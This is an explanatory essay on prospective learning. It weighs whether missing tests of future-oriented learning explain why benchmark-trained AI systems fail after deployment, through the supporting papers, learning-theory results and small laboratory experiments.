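# Why AI systems that succeed on benchmarks fail in the real world, and whether missing tests of future-oriented learning explain it

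## The claim that AI trained in games fails in the real world

AI researchers build and compare many of their systems in benchmark environments, which are fixed, repeatable settings with a scoring rule, such as a video game, a driving simulator or a set of software tasks. A high score there does not guarantee that a system will work elsewhere, and researchers disagree about how often systems fail outside the benchmark, how badly, and why. To explain these failures, one group of neuroscientists and machine-learning researchers argues that success in the real world depends heavily on learning now for a future that will differ from the past, and that most artificial test environments do not call for this ability.

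*Prospective Learning: Back to the Future* (Future Learning Collective, 2022) makes this claim in a few sentences of section 5.2. It is a position paper by a group of more than sixty named members, led from Johns Hopkins, Carnegie Mellon and the University of Pennsylvania, and it offers a framework and a research programme but no experiments of its own. According to the paper, AI researchers often study their systems in rich and complex settings, such as video games and autonomous vehicles, yet those same systems, "or similar ones", "often catastrophically fail in real-world environments". The paper says "part of" this failure is "likely" due to the weight that the real world puts on future-oriented learning. This leaves room for other causes, and the paper does not say how large the part is.

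### Agents, and why researchers put them in games

An agent is a system that chooses actions in an environment, such as a program that steers the car in a racing game. A system that only labels or predicts, such as a program that names the objects in a photograph, is not an agent. Most game-playing agents in this literature learn by reinforcement learning (RL), which is trial and error aimed at collecting as much reward as possible, usually the game's own points. Training produces a policy, the rule the agent uses to pick an action based on what it observes.

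Trial and error needs a great many trials, and this is the main reason for using games. Togelius (2016), in *AI Researchers, Video Games Are Your Friends!*, recalls starting a doctorate on robots that would learn from their mistakes, and giving the plan up. A robot would have had to attempt each task thousands of times, at perhaps a few minutes an attempt, so even a simple experiment would have taken several days, and the robot would usually have broken down before the end. Its behaviour could also drift as the batteries ran low and the motors warmed up. A video game is cheap, many games run far faster than real time, and nobody gets hurt when the agent crashes. A game also allows a reset, a return to the starting state so that the agent can try again, which life mostly does not. Every attempt can begin from the same place, and two laboratories can compare their scores. (The drifting motors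 that Togelius was glad to be rid of are, on a small scale, the sort of change that the Future Learning Collective thinks learners ought to face.)

AI scores in games rose quickly. *A Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (Shao et al., 2019) lists results across 57 Atari games as percentages of a human baseline. The median went from 79% for DQN in 2015 to 434% for Ape-X DQN in 2018. But Togelius, an advocate of games, warned that such gains may be specific to the game. In one car-racing competition, the early leaders evolved neural networks to keep the car on the track. In later years, most of the best entrants used hand-written rules for this and used learning only to pick up the shape of the track. The driving improved, but he thought this was clever engineering for one race and taught researchers very little about intelligence in general. According to the survey *Deep Learning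 for Video Game Playing* (2017), the vast majority of work on deep learning in games dealt with a single game, or even a single task within one.

### Learning for a future that differs from the past

Standard machine learning theory assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as past ones. A learner sees examples, each pairing an input X with the right response Y, and chooses a rule h. The rule's risk is R(h) = E[ℓ(h(X), Y)], where ℓ measures how wrong a response is and the average runs over the distribution that supplied the examples. The Future Learning Collective calls learning under this assumption retrospective learning. For example, a retrospective learner that has seen labelled pictures of some objects can name those objects in new pictures. The Collective grants that the assumption covers a wide range of useful work, and credits it with the field's successes in vision,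 language, protein folding and RL itself.

The assumption is often false. Distribution shift is any difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it is used in. It need not involve change over time. For example, engineers might train a car's vision system in cities and then send the car into the countryside. In a non-stationary environment, the rules, data or rewards change over time, so a policy that worked last month may stop working even if the agent stays in the same place.

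Prospective learning is learning from the past in order to do well on future data or tasks that are expected to differ from it. In the white paper's formula, the single fixed distribution gives way to the distribution of the future given the past. This can only help if the past holds some clue to what is coming. The authors therefore assume a world that changes somewhat predictably, and they admit that without further assumptions the problem would be intractable. (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues, in *Prospective Learning: Learning for a Dynamic Future*, later gave the idea a full mathematical theory.)

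Ordinary RL also aims at future reward, and Kording, one of the white paper's lead authors, uses a rat in a maze to explain how prospective learning differs in the blog post *Prospective Learning: Anticipating a Changing Future*. Standard RL looks for one policy π that minimizes the expected sum of future costs, with later costs counting for less, while the layout of the maze, the water and the predators follow fixed rules. In prospective learning, the rules θₜ and the cost function cₜ can change over time, and the agent has to estimate how they will evolve. It then needs a sequence of policies, πₜ, πₜ₊₁ and so on, because the best route changes between drought and rain.

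Kording also raises the objection that his scheme can always be turned back into an ordinary RL problem with fixed rules, by including the changing rules in a larger description of the world's state. He replies that keeping the fast and slow changes apart helps people think about them more concretely. This modest defence makes prospective learning a different way of setting up the problem. It leaves open whether an ordinary RL agent would cope if its designers gave it a long enough history and enough changing worlds to practise on.

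The Future Learning Collective breaks prospective learning into four capacities, including continual learning and constraints. Continual learning means acquiring new skills in sequence while keeping, and ideally improving, old ones that are still useful. For example, a pianist who practises arpeggios after learning some Mozart will play the Mozart better, and later Bach too. Neural networks often lose the ability to do an old task when they learn a new one. Constraints are built-in assumptions that narrow the search for a solution, so the learner needs less data and finds answers that carry over to later problems. Newly hatched chicks, for instance, divide what they see into objects with hardly any experience of objects.

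The white paper uses "curiosity" to mean acting to get information that may be useful later, even when there is no reward now. Rats do this when they explore unfamiliar places without being fed for it. Causal estimation means working out which events cause which. Because rain and wet grass occur together, a learner can predict either from the other using statistics alone, but it needs a causal model to know that watering the lawn will not bring rain.

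The paper acknowledges that machine-learning researchers were already working on all four. Its new proposal is that a learner needs them together. The paper also concedes that cognitive scientists have not yet run careful experiments to measure prospective learning as a whole, so the proposal is still a hypothesis about animals as well as machines.

### The evidence cited for "catastrophically fail"

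The white paper supports the phrase with five references, none of which is a study of an agent trained in a game. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy, King and colleagues, 2014) discusses Google Flu Trends, a forecasting system that badly overestimated doctor visits for flu-like illness. *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016) covers data mining and employment discrimination law. Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* (2016) is about big data and inequality. *Design AI so that it's fair* (Zou and Schiebinger, 2018) is a comment article on biased data. The last reference is Angharad Valdivia's review of *Algorithms of Oppression*, Safiya Noble's book about search engines and racism.

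These works document real failures, but of systems that predict, rank or classify. They often give more ordinary causes than a missing capacity for future-oriented learning. Zou and Schiebinger mainly blame skewed training data. More than 45% of the pictures in ImageNet, a collection that many image classifiers learn from, came from the United States, home to 4% of the world's population, while China and India together supplied 3%. These classifiers labelled a photograph of an American bride in white "bride" and a photograph of a North Indian bride "costume". The error did not come from a change over time, since North Indian brides already existed when the pictures were collected. A more representative collection should largely correct it.

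Two details in Zou and Schiebinger's article are more relevant to the white paper's concern. Computer scientists usually draw their test data at random from the same pool as the training data, so the test inherits the pool's biases and cannot expose them. Such a test relies on the retrospective assumption. The article also describes a feedback loop in translation software. Each time a program defaults to "he said", it adds to the masculine pronouns on the web, which later programs learn from. A system that alters its own future data is in a non-stationary environment, though they do not attribute the original error to non-stationarity.

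The white paper's introduction gives two more examples of failure. One is a self-driving car whose vision system, trained in cities, did not recognise a tractor trailer crossing a country road. The other is medical diagnosis software applied to groups that were scarce in its training data. The car is at least an agent, and its error was dangerous. But both examples involve a shift from one place or population to another, and neither requires the world to change while the system is learning.

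The closest support for the claim about games is in a separate passage of section 5, where the authors say that RL agents may beat humans at the games they trained on and still have "extreme difficulty transferring skills across games", even when the new game has similar rules. They cite three works. The survey by Shao and colleagues fits only loosely. It calls transfer between tasks in Minecraft a major challenge, but it also reports an agent that reuses skills there and shows potential to carry knowledge to related tasks with no further training. The other two are a 2020 paper by Erik Peterson, Timothy Verstynen and colleagues on learning strategies that generalise, and a 2021 paper by Arghyadeep Das and colleagues on using transfer between similar Atari games to improve performance. Poor transfer between games makes it plausible that a game-trained agent would do badly outside games, but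 it doesn't show that one did.

The white paper uses the phrase "catastrophically fail" a second time in section 4, where it makes a theoretical point. The authors assert that algorithms built only for a world with fixed rules will fail in this way when the rewards, the rules and even the kinds of input and output may all change later. This is close to true by definition, and it is not evidence of how often deployed systems encounter such conditions.

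The 2022 white paper's claim about games does not appear in the 2023 conference version, *Prospective Learning: Principled Extrapolation to the Future* (De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues). The conference version cites none of the five works on failure and none of the three on transfer between games. It makes the weaker claim that prospective learning describes many real-world problems that "currently stymie" AI, and it conjectures that some sequences of tasks are learnable prospectively but not retrospectively. The omission need not be a retraction, since a conference paper has less room than a white paper.

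### Three claims in one passage

The passage in section 5.2 combines three claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The claim is that agents that do well in benchmark environments often fail catastrophically outside them. To test it, researchers have to measure the performance of the same agent, or a close relative, outside the benchmark. A failure is catastrophic if performance falls to near or below chance, or if the error is seriously harmful; anything less is a partial drop. Zou and Schiebinger report, for example, that commercial face-recognition systems got the gender of darker-skinned women wrong 35% of the time, compared with 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so by the first criterion this is a large partial drop. Whether it meets the second depends on what the system is used for.

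The cause claim is that missing prospective demands explain part of the failure. A prospective demand is a feature of an environment that makes success depend on prospective learning, such as information that becomes useful only in a later, different task. Examples of failure alone cannot settle this claim, because skewed data or an inaccurate simulator could produce the same result. Comparing environments that differ in the prospective demand and as little else as possible would help. If an agent fails in its first minute on a new road, before anything has had time to change, that is weak evidence for the cause claim but may be good evidence for the failure claim.

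The environment claim is that test worlds that demand prospective abilities would reveal the failure in advance, or reduce it if agents trained in them. The Future Learning Collective supports only part of this claim. It proposes video-game worlds that place heavy demands on prospective abilities, rather than abandoning games, so that researchers can compare AI systems directly with animals. It notes that monkeys and rats have already learned to play video games. Judging by the Collective's suggestions for animal experiments, such a world might contain a sequence of tasks in which some return later, information that is useful only for a future task, and misleading correlations that a learner has to distinguish from causes.

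The white paper offers no evidence that agents trained in such worlds would fail less outside them. Even if they did, that would not prove the claim about why agents fail, because richer training worlds are also more varied, and the variety alone might explain the improvement.

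## Learning theory: what happens to a learner that ignores time

Ignoring time is provably enough on its own to make a learner fail on some processes, but on others a learner that ignores time does as well as any learner could. Learning theory can therefore settle this preliminary point about the cause claim.

### Why a test score normally predicts later performance

Leslie Valiant introduced the standard theory, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, in 1984. It assumes a fixed distribution. A learner uses n independent samples to pick one rule from its hypothesis class, the set of rules it can consider. A family of tasks is PAC-learnable if some learner can meet any standard of accuracy, given enough data. Formally, for every margin ε and every failure probability δ, the risk of the chosen rule is within ε of the best in the class with probability at least 1 − δ when n is large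 enough.

A learner usually chooses a rule by empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which picks the rule with the lowest average loss on the samples. ERM works if the class contains a good rule and the average loss on the samples approaches the true risk quickly enough for every rule in the class at once.

Benchmark scores measured on samples held back from training rely on the same assumption. *Learning under Distributional Drift* (Zaichyk, 2025) restates the standard result that the gap between measured and true risk shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of independent samples. If a rule errs 20% of the time, a test of 100 cases will typically miss that figure by about 4 percentage points, and a test of 10,000 cases by about 0.4. This calculation doesn't use the dates of the cases, so the score is as good a guide to next year as to last year if the distribution stays the same.

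### Prospective risk

In *Prospective Learning: Learning for a Dynamic Future* (2024), De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues drop that condition. They model the data as a stochastic process, a random sequence Z₁, Z₂, … in which each Zₜ pairs an input Xₜ with the correct response Yₜ. The distribution can change from step to step and depend on what came before. A hypothesis is now an infinite sequence of predictors h = (h₁, h₂, …), one for each time step, or equivalently a single rule that takes the time as an extra input. A time-agnostic learner is the special case in which all the predictors are the same.

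The prospective risk of h at time t is

Rₜ(h) = E[ lim sup (1/τ) Σ ℓ(s, hₛ(Xₛ), Yₛ) | z₁, …, zₜ ],

where the sum runs over the future times s = t+1, …, t+τ, and τ goes to infinity. In words, it is the expected average loss over the whole future, given the data seen so far. The "lim sup" covers cases in which the average never settles down, by taking the highest level to which it keeps returning. The loss ℓ has time as one of its arguments, so the goals can change as well as the data. The formula scores the sequence that the learner would commit to at time t, with no further data to correct it.

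A plain average gives next week no more weight than the distant future. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (Bai, Shuai and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies each future loss by a weight that never increases as the loss gets further away in time. Averages also hide rare disasters. De Silva and colleagues note that expected loss may be the wrong target when people must balance value against risk, as in managing a portfolio. Prospective risk can reflect a drop in performance to chance level, but it is a poor measure of a single, seriously harmful error.

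### Four scenarios

De Silva and colleagues illustrate the definition with four scenarios. In each, the outcome is 0 or 1 and the input never varies, so the input doesn't help the learner predict the outcome.

In the simplest scenario, which is ordinary PAC learning, the outcomes are independent and always follow the same distribution. If each outcome is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, the best policy is to predict 0 every time and be wrong 20% of the time. A time-agnostic learner finds this rule once it has enough data.

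The next scenario keeps the outcomes independent but lets the distribution change. Suppose that a 1 has probability 0.2 at odd times and 0.8 at even times. Simple rules then have these error rates:

| Rule | Odd times | Even times | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 0 | 20% | 80% | 50% |
| Always predict 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Repeat the latest outcome | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Predict the opposite of the latest outcome | 32% | 32% | 32% |
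| Predict 0 at odd times, 1 at even times | 20% | 20% | 20% |

On a benchmark that covers only odd times, "always predict 0" errs 20% of the time, and no rule can do better. A larger test set would only make that figure more precise. At even times the same rule errs 80% of the time, far worse than tossing a coin. The alternating rule errs 20% of the time at both odd and even times, but its benchmark score is the same, so the score gives no reason to prefer it.

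This example has two separate faults. The rule ignores time, so its overall error can't fall below 50%, whichever fixed prediction it makes. The test covers only half of the cycle, which causes the gap between the test result and later performance. If the developers had sampled odd and even times equally, "always predict 0" would have had a 50% error rate in the test, and they would have seen the problem before deployment.

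The fourth row of the table complicates the idea of ignoring time, because "predict the opposite of the latest outcome" uses no clock but still beats chance by taking recent history as an input. With a long enough record, a rule could infer whether the current step is odd or even and get close to 20%. *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data* (2025) gives a limit on using history this way: a model that receives only the last k observations cannot reach the lowest possible risk unless the uncertainty due to its short memory is negligible.

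In the third scenario, outcomes also depend on one another. Suppose a chain has two states, and at each step it stays put with probability 0.1 and switches with probability 0.9. If it is in state 0 now, it will probably be in state 1 next and back in state 0 after that, but at any step it may stay put and break the alternation. The lowest possible error rate for predicting k steps ahead is (1 − 0.8ᵏ)/2, which is 10% for one step, 18% for two, 24% for three and 45% for ten, and approaches 50% as k grows.

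Prospective risk averages over an endless future, so for this chain it is 50% for every learner, with or without a clock. De Silva and colleagues therefore also consider a discounted version, in which each further step counts for γ = 0.9 times as much as the one before. The lowest achievable risk is then

½ − (1 − γ) × 0.8 / (2(1 − 0.8γ)) = 0.357.

A learner that predicts whichever outcome has been more common so far does no better than chance. The gain from looking ahead therefore depends on how far ahead the learner needs to look. In a lopsided chain, there may be no long-run gain. For example, if state 0 persists with probability 0.9 and state 1 with probability 0.5, the chain spends five-sixths of its time in state 0. Always predicting 0 then achieves the best possible long-run error, which is one-sixth.

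*Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution* (2026) covers a harsher case, in which the distribution jumps from time to time and each jump is independent of all earlier data. A learner with data up to time t−1 cannot consistently pre-empt such a jump, because nothing in its data bears on it. The paper shows that one model, refitted at each step, attains the lowest risk achievable with the information available, so foresight adds nothing to regular retraining in this case.

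In the last of the four scenarios, which is the closest to an agent's situation, the learner's predictions affect what happens next. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*, give the example of spammers changing their behaviour to get past a spam filter once it is in use. In the worked example from De Silva and colleagues, the state persists with probability θ₀ after a prediction of 0 and θ₁ after a prediction of 1. But both values are 0.1 in the case they plot, so the prediction doesn't affect the outcome and the problem is the same as the earlier two-state chain.

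### When a fixed rule cannot beat chance

De Silva and colleagues define two grades of success for a family of processes. With enough data, a strong prospective learner gets arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk with arbitrarily high probability. A weak prospective learner need only beat chance by some fixed margin. Time-agnostic ERM picks the single rule with the lowest average loss on past data. They show in Proposition 1 that this method is not even a weak learner for some processes, and is a weak but not a strong learner for others.

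The proof of the first part needs only two equally likely inputs, −1 and 1, and labels that swap between odd and even times. If a fixed rule labels an input correctly at odd times, it labels it incorrectly at even times, and vice versa, so its two error rates add up to 1 and average one half. More data or a bigger network would not reduce this error, but a rule that alternates between odd and even times can avoid errors entirely.

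For the second part they add a third input, 0, and swap only its label. A fixed rule can always be right about −1 and 1, but it is wrong about 0 half the time, so one answer in six is wrong. That beats chance, though the alternating rule still makes no errors. (The printed proof puts the floor at one-third, apparently by adding the odd-time and even-time errors where it should average them. The proposition holds either way.)

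The damage therefore depends on how much of the task changes. An example in the paper's appendix shows it growing gradually. A classifier separates two groups by one measurement, and at every second step the measurements of both groups shift by the same amount. Suppose the group averages are two standard deviations apart. A rule that allows for the shift errs 15.9% of the time. By the paper's formula, a fixed rule errs 16.6% of the time if the shift is half a standard deviation, 18.8% if it is one, and 26.1% if it is two. These drops in performance are partial, and the smallest would be hard to notice in practice. Proposition 1 proves catastrophic failure in some cases, but in those cases the process comes close to reversing the right answers.

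### What a learner gains from a clock

Theorem 1 in the same paper gives the positive result, for a learner that De Silva and colleagues call prospective ERM. This learner chooses a sequence of predictors, whereas ordinary ERM chooses a single one. For each candidate sequence, it calculates the running average loss on past data at a range of times up to the present. It then picks the sequence whose highest average is lowest. In practice, this amounts to ordinary training with time as an additional input.

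The theorem states that prospective ERM is a strong learner under assumptions that include a process from a finite family and a rich enough hypothesis class. The learner searches larger and larger classes as data accumulate, and the risk of the best sequence in them has to approach the lowest achievable risk. A designer can easily choose classes that don't meet this requirement, because the way a network encodes time limits the patterns it can learn. Bai and colleagues found that an encoding made of sine and cosine waves suited a repeating process, while one made of powers of t suited a steady trend but did badly on the repeating process.

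The remaining assumption is that long-run error can be estimated from past data. The gap between the loss on past data and the long-run future loss must shrink to zero for all candidates in the class at once. This assumption replaces the fixed distribution in PAC learning, so the data may change over time as long as the gap still shrinks to zero.

Theorem 2 gives a setting in which this assumption holds. If a countable list of candidate sequences (one that could be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on) can approach the lowest achievable risk, then a suitable schedule for enlarging the class exists. However, the schedule constructed in the paper depends on the probabilities of the processes themselves, which a designer would not normally know.

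When a process repeats with period T, the learner in effect solves T separate problems, one for each point in the cycle, and the amount of data it needs grows at most linearly with T. The learner does not have to know the period in advance, as long as the period has some upper limit. For processes in general, Theorem 1 guarantees success only in the limit and gives no figure for how long that takes.

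Theorem 1 is about predictors, not the agents in the claim about games. Bai, Acharyya and colleagues have since proved a similar result for agents whose actions affect what they observe, in a single run without resets. It makes much the same assumptions and also holds only in the limit. They describe convergence rates for finite amounts of data as an open problem.

### Learners that track change

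Methods from other branches of machine learning adapt to change after it happens. They are a fairer comparison for prospective learning than a model that is never updated.

Online learning is the most cautious of them because it assumes nothing about the source of the data, which an adversary may even choose. Theorists judge an online learner by its regret, which is its total loss minus that of the best single rule in hindsight. This standard can be very easy to meet. In the odd-and-even example, the best single rule errs about half the time, so a useless learner that always predicts 0 has almost no regret.

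The Future Learning Collective objects that a continual learner needs at least one fresh sample after every change, no matter how many changes it has seen. A learner that knew the pattern would need none. How much this matters depends on how often the task changes. A learner that takes 10 cases to recover spends about 1% of its time recovering if the task switches every 1,000 cases, and half its time if the task switches every 20. De Silva and colleagues accept that minimising the current loss and minimising the future loss are closely related problems when the data evolve slowly.

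*Fast Rates for Nonstationary Weighted Risk Minimization* (Brock and Nagler, 2026) analyses this kind of tracking for learners that give each past case a weight wₜ, usually higher for recent cases. Brock and Nagler call prediction of the next case "hopeless without further assumptions", since its distribution may be unrelated to the earlier ones. If the distribution drifts slowly or changes abruptly only now and then, they can bound the excess risk by the sum of a learning error and a drift error. The learning error comes from having limited data, and it grows as the effective sample size, 1/Σwₜ², falls. The drift error comes from fitting past data whose distribution differs from the current one.

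Averaging more readings reduces noise but makes a learner lag further behind a trend. Suppose a quantity rises by 0.01 with every reading, and the readings have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner predicts the next true level by averaging the latest readings. Its mean squared error is 0.10 with 10 readings, nearly all from noise, and 0.27 with 100 readings, nearly all from lag. The error is lowest, at 0.057, with about 27 readings. A learner that fitted a straight line could remove the lag, which is the kind of gain prospective learning is meant to provide.

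Weights can also capture a pattern. In the odd-and-even example, a designer could predict even times from even-time cases alone, which would remove the drift error but halve the sample. However, the designer must first know or discover the pattern, and common weighting schemes depend only on a case's age. Brock and Nagler's bounds also cover only the next step, whereas prospective risk covers the whole future.

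Some changes in the data do not affect what a learner should learn. *Beyond Discrepancy*, a second paper by Brock and Nagler (2026), argues that a drift bound should depend on how far the best predictor moves, which the usual measures of change in the distribution can greatly overstate. In one of its examples, the variance of the noise rises from 0.12 to 2.72 by step 200 while the best predictor stays the same, so old data remain as useful as new data. Users would still see the errors grow, and no learner, prospective or otherwise, could prevent it. A fall in performance after deployment is therefore not enough to show that the system should have learned differently.

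Zaichyk applies the same sort of analysis to the test score. She asks how well a system's performance so far predicts its performance at the next step, and bounds the expected gap by a quantity of order 1/√T + C/T. C is the total distance the data distribution moves over T steps, including movement that the system causes, as when a recommender changes its users' tastes. A longer test shrinks the first term, but it doesn't shrink the second if the distribution keeps moving at the same average rate. Zaichyk also proves that for some processes no bound can shrink faster than this, and that past performance may not be enough to detect the effect of the drift.

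Her measure counts only distance, not pattern. The odd-and-even process moves a long way at every step, so it counts as fast drift even though it is easy to predict. Theories of tracking and of prospective learning therefore differ on which environments are hard. A learner that tracks has trouble with rapid change, while one that looks ahead can handle rapid change if it is regular but has trouble with change that has no pattern.

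### From the theorems to deployed systems

Proposition 1 proves only that some processes defeat every fixed rule. How common such processes are outside mathematics is an empirical question. The proposition explains a particular failure only if the best rule changed enough to matter. Foresight would have been the remedy only if the change also followed a pattern that the training data could reveal and was too fast for retraining to keep up.

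Many deployed systems also differ from the learner in the proposition, which outputs one rule and applies it for ever. Their owners may retrain them, and they may carry a memory of recent events, as recurrent neural networks do. De Silva and colleagues regard these networks as reasonable candidates for meeting the conditions of Theorem 1. Training on a game with fixed rules does not by itself make an agent with a memory time-agnostic. However, the memory does not guarantee that the agent learned to anticipate anything, and a game with fixed rules gives it little reason to learn this.

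The theorems also don't show whether a failure comes from missing foresight or from another cause, such as an inaccurate simulator. One could model the simulator's error as a process that changes once, at deployment, but a learner could anticipate that change only if its training data contained some clue to it.

The paper asserts that deployed machine-learning systems have proven extremely fragile in certain real-world settings, but it analyses no deployed system. It leaves open whether weak and strong learnability coincide for prospective learning, as they do in the classic PAC setting for two-way classification. It also leaves open exactly which real-world applications are those where prospective methods will outperform PAC learning.

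## Laboratory experiments with learners that take time into account

The researchers who developed the theory also tested it on small tasks in which the right answer changes on a schedule. Learners that received the time as an input did well, while those without it did badly, in some cases no better than chance. How strongly these results support the causal claim depends on what the experimenters gave to one learner and withheld from the other.

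### Labels that change on a timetable

In *Prospective Learning: Learning for a Dynamic Future*, De Silva and colleagues' simplest task is to label single numbers, each between 1 and 2 or between −2 and −1. The learner receives one labelled example at each step. The correct label is the number's sign for the first 20 steps and the opposite sign for the next 20, and then the original rule returns.

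The harder tasks use images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Each collection provides four overlapping tasks, made up of classes 1–5, 4–7, 6–9 and 8–10, with the labels numbered from 1 within each task. A picture from class 4 therefore has the label 4 in the first task and the label 1 in the second. The task changes every 10 steps, so a full cycle takes 40.

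The experiment compared prospective ERM with three existing methods. Follow-the-Leader trains a network on all past data and is in effect ordinary ERM. Online gradient descent adjusts the network once per step, using the last eight examples. Bayesian gradient descent is a continual-learning method for cases where the learner isn't told when the task changes. Prospective ERM trains the same kind of network as Follow-the-Leader on the same data, but adds an encoding of the time to its inputs. All the networks are tiny by current standards, and the one for CIFAR-10 has about 120,000 parameters.

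To score a learner, De Silva and colleagues froze it at some time t and measured its error on the remaining steps. They repeated this for 15 to 40 values of t, with five random seeds for each. The image sequences ran to 50,000 steps.

On the synthetic task, where chance error is 0.5, the error of prospective ERM fell to zero. Bai and colleagues later wrote in *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* that the online methods did no better than chance on this kind of task. On the image tasks, chance error is 0.742, the average for guessing among five, four, four and three classes. De Silva and colleagues report that the error of prospective ERM dropped steeply on these tasks too and approached the lowest achievable level, while the three other methods did far worse.

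However, a learner that ignores time can still beat chance on the image tasks. Classes 1, 2, 3 and 10 each belong to only one task, so their labels never change. If all tasks are equally common, and so are all classes within each task, a fixed rule that recognised every picture perfectly would be wrong 35% of the time, less than half the error rate of random guessing. A learner that ignores time is certain to fail catastrophically only on the synthetic task, where every label reverses.

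The scoring also put the online methods at a disadvantage. Their purpose is to keep adjusting as data arrive, and freezing them takes that away. De Silva and colleagues did plot the error at each single step as well, and for many of the online methods it jumped whenever the task switched. But with one example per step and a new task every 10 steps, a learner sees at most ten pictures from the current image task before the task changes, which leaves it little time to recover. (Follow-the-Leader did as well as the two online methods or better, which the authors put down to the difficulty of tuning online training.)

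De Silva and colleagues explain that they made their own tasks because the data in established continual learning benchmarks do not change in a predictable way, so there is nothing to anticipate. That is a fair reason for a first demonstration, but it means the experiments show prospective ERM working on problems chosen because it could work on them. They do not show how common such problems are.

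### How much the clock gives away

The encoding of time is a list of 50 numbers, the sines and cosines of ωᵢt, where ωᵢ = π/i and i runs from 1 to 25, so the waves repeat every 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 50 steps. The synthetic task and the image tasks all repeat every 40 steps, and one sine-cosine pair has exactly that period. The network still has to learn which waves matter and how to use them, but it doesn't have to construct a signal with that period.

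De Silva and colleagues found that performance depended heavily on the choice of waves. They also tried the frequencies from the original Transformer, the network design behind most language models. Many of those waves change very slowly, and the networks that used them performed poorly on the MNIST tasks. Performance also depended on where the encoding entered the network. On CIFAR-10, joining it to the picture at the input, instead of adding it after the layers that process the picture, raised the error by almost 0.2.

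Two experiments in the paper's appendix show more clearly what a clock contributes, because they differ in only one feature. In both, the task switches with probability 0.9 at every step, but in one the process also returns to the first task every 10 steps. With that regular return, Prospective ERM approached the lowest achievable error and Follow-the-Leader did not. By calculation, the best rule for the synthetic version errs about 28% of the time with a clock and about 48% without one. Without the regular return, the two learners did equally well, and both approached the lowest achievable long-run error, which a fixed rule can reach.

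They also did about equally well when near steps counted more than distant ones (a discount factor of 0.95). By the formula for the two-state chain, a forecaster that knew the current task could get the discounted error down to about 42%. But the time doesn't reveal which task is current, so a learner needs to remember what has just happened. Knowing the time helps when tasks change on a schedule. De Silva and colleagues' other problems with random switching also have a schedule, with a different pair of tasks coming into play every 10 steps.

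*Prospective Learning in Retrospect* relaxed some of these conditions. The earlier experiments assumed exactly one example per step. Bai and colleagues let the number vary at random around an average of one, so that more than a third of the steps had no example, and the network with a clock still learned the synthetic task. When they trained the network on a stream, showing it each example only once, it needed nearly ten times as many examples as the 250 or so it needed when it could revisit stored data. They also replaced the network with an ensemble of decision trees, which learned faster than the network when given the time as an input but did not reliably converge without it.

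### Foraging with one life

These learners only label things. The foraging experiments are more relevant to the claim about agents. Bai and colleagues introduced them in the same paper and developed them in *Optimal Control of the Future via Prospective Learning with Control*.

The agent lives on a row of seven cells. At each step it can stay or move to a neighbouring cell. Two of the cells, A and B, are patches that provide reward, three cells apart. The agent collects whatever its own cell offers at that moment and doesn't see what the other cells offer. It has a single life, with no resets, and aims to collect as much reward as possible.

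In the 2025 version the patches take turns, with a change every 10 steps. In Bai and colleagues' later formulas, each patch refills every 10 steps and B runs five steps out of phase with A. At step s, the rewards are

A: e^(−(s mod 10)/τ)  B: e^(−((s + 5) mod 10)/τ),

where τ sets how fast the reward fades. A refills at steps 0, 10 and 20, and B at steps 5, 15 and 25.

In this example, the reward halves at every step. The table shows the reward each of three agents collects through one cycle and which patch it comes from.

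| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves early | A: 1 | A: 1/2 | A: 1/4 | 0 | 0 | B: 1 | B: 1/2 | B: 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves when the other patch refills | B: 1/32 | 0 | 0 | A: 1/8 | A: 1/16 | A: 1/32 | 0 | 0 | B: 1/8 | B: 1/16 |
| Never leaves A | A: 1 | A: 1/2 | A: 1/4 | A: 1/8 | A: 1/16 | A: 1/32 | A: 1/64 | A: 1/128 | A: 1/256 | A: 1/512 |

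The agent that leaves early moves away from A after step 2, when A still has some left and B is almost empty. It collects nothing for two steps, reaches B just as B refills, and collects 3.5 over the cycle. The agent that sets off only when the other patch refills always arrives three steps late and collects 0.44, less than the 2.0 it would get by never moving. Reacting promptly therefore can't replace anticipating the refill here, even for an agent that could see the other patch.

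In the 2025 experiment, Bai and colleagues used an actor-critic agent, a standard RL design in which one part chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. The agent received its location and its last 20 actions as input. The standard version did not find the optimal pattern. A version trained on a prospective objective, which in practice gives more weight to recent events, came closer but left each patch a few steps too soon. When the encoding of time was added to this version, the agent followed the optimal plan. Bai and colleagues call these results preliminary.

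### ProForg and its competitors

The later paper introduces an algorithm called ProForg, short for "prospective forager", which the published version renames PLuC. During a warm-up, the agent moves almost at random and records its rewards. The algorithm then fits two ordinary regression models to the record, one to predict the immediate reward at a given cell and time, and the other to predict the discounted total of later rewards from that cell and time.

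At every step, ProForg lists all the paths the agent could take over a short horizon of H steps. With two possible moves and six steps, for example, there are 64. It gives each path the score

ĝⁱ(1) + γĝⁱ(2) + … + γᴴ⁻¹ĝⁱ(H) + γᴴĝᵖ(H),

where ĝⁱ(h) is the predicted immediate reward at the h-th cell of the path, ĝᵖ(H) is the predicted later reward from the last cell, and γ is the discount factor. The agent takes only the first step of the best path, records the reward, refits both models and searches again. On the track above, a six-step search can see past the two empty steps to the full patch beyond. The estimate of later reward stands in for everything after the horizon. When the authors removed either part, performance got worse.

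They measured regret, the gap between the agent's reward and that of the best possible agent, and compared ProForg with two established RL algorithms. Fitted Q-iteration (FQI) repeatedly estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trains a policy to earn reward while keeping its behaviour somewhat random, so that it keeps exploring. In their usual form, neither algorithm reached the optimum, however long it ran. With time as an additional input, both reached zero regret, as ProForg did, but needed orders of magnitude more experience. ProForg converged about 20 steps after a 200-step warm-up.

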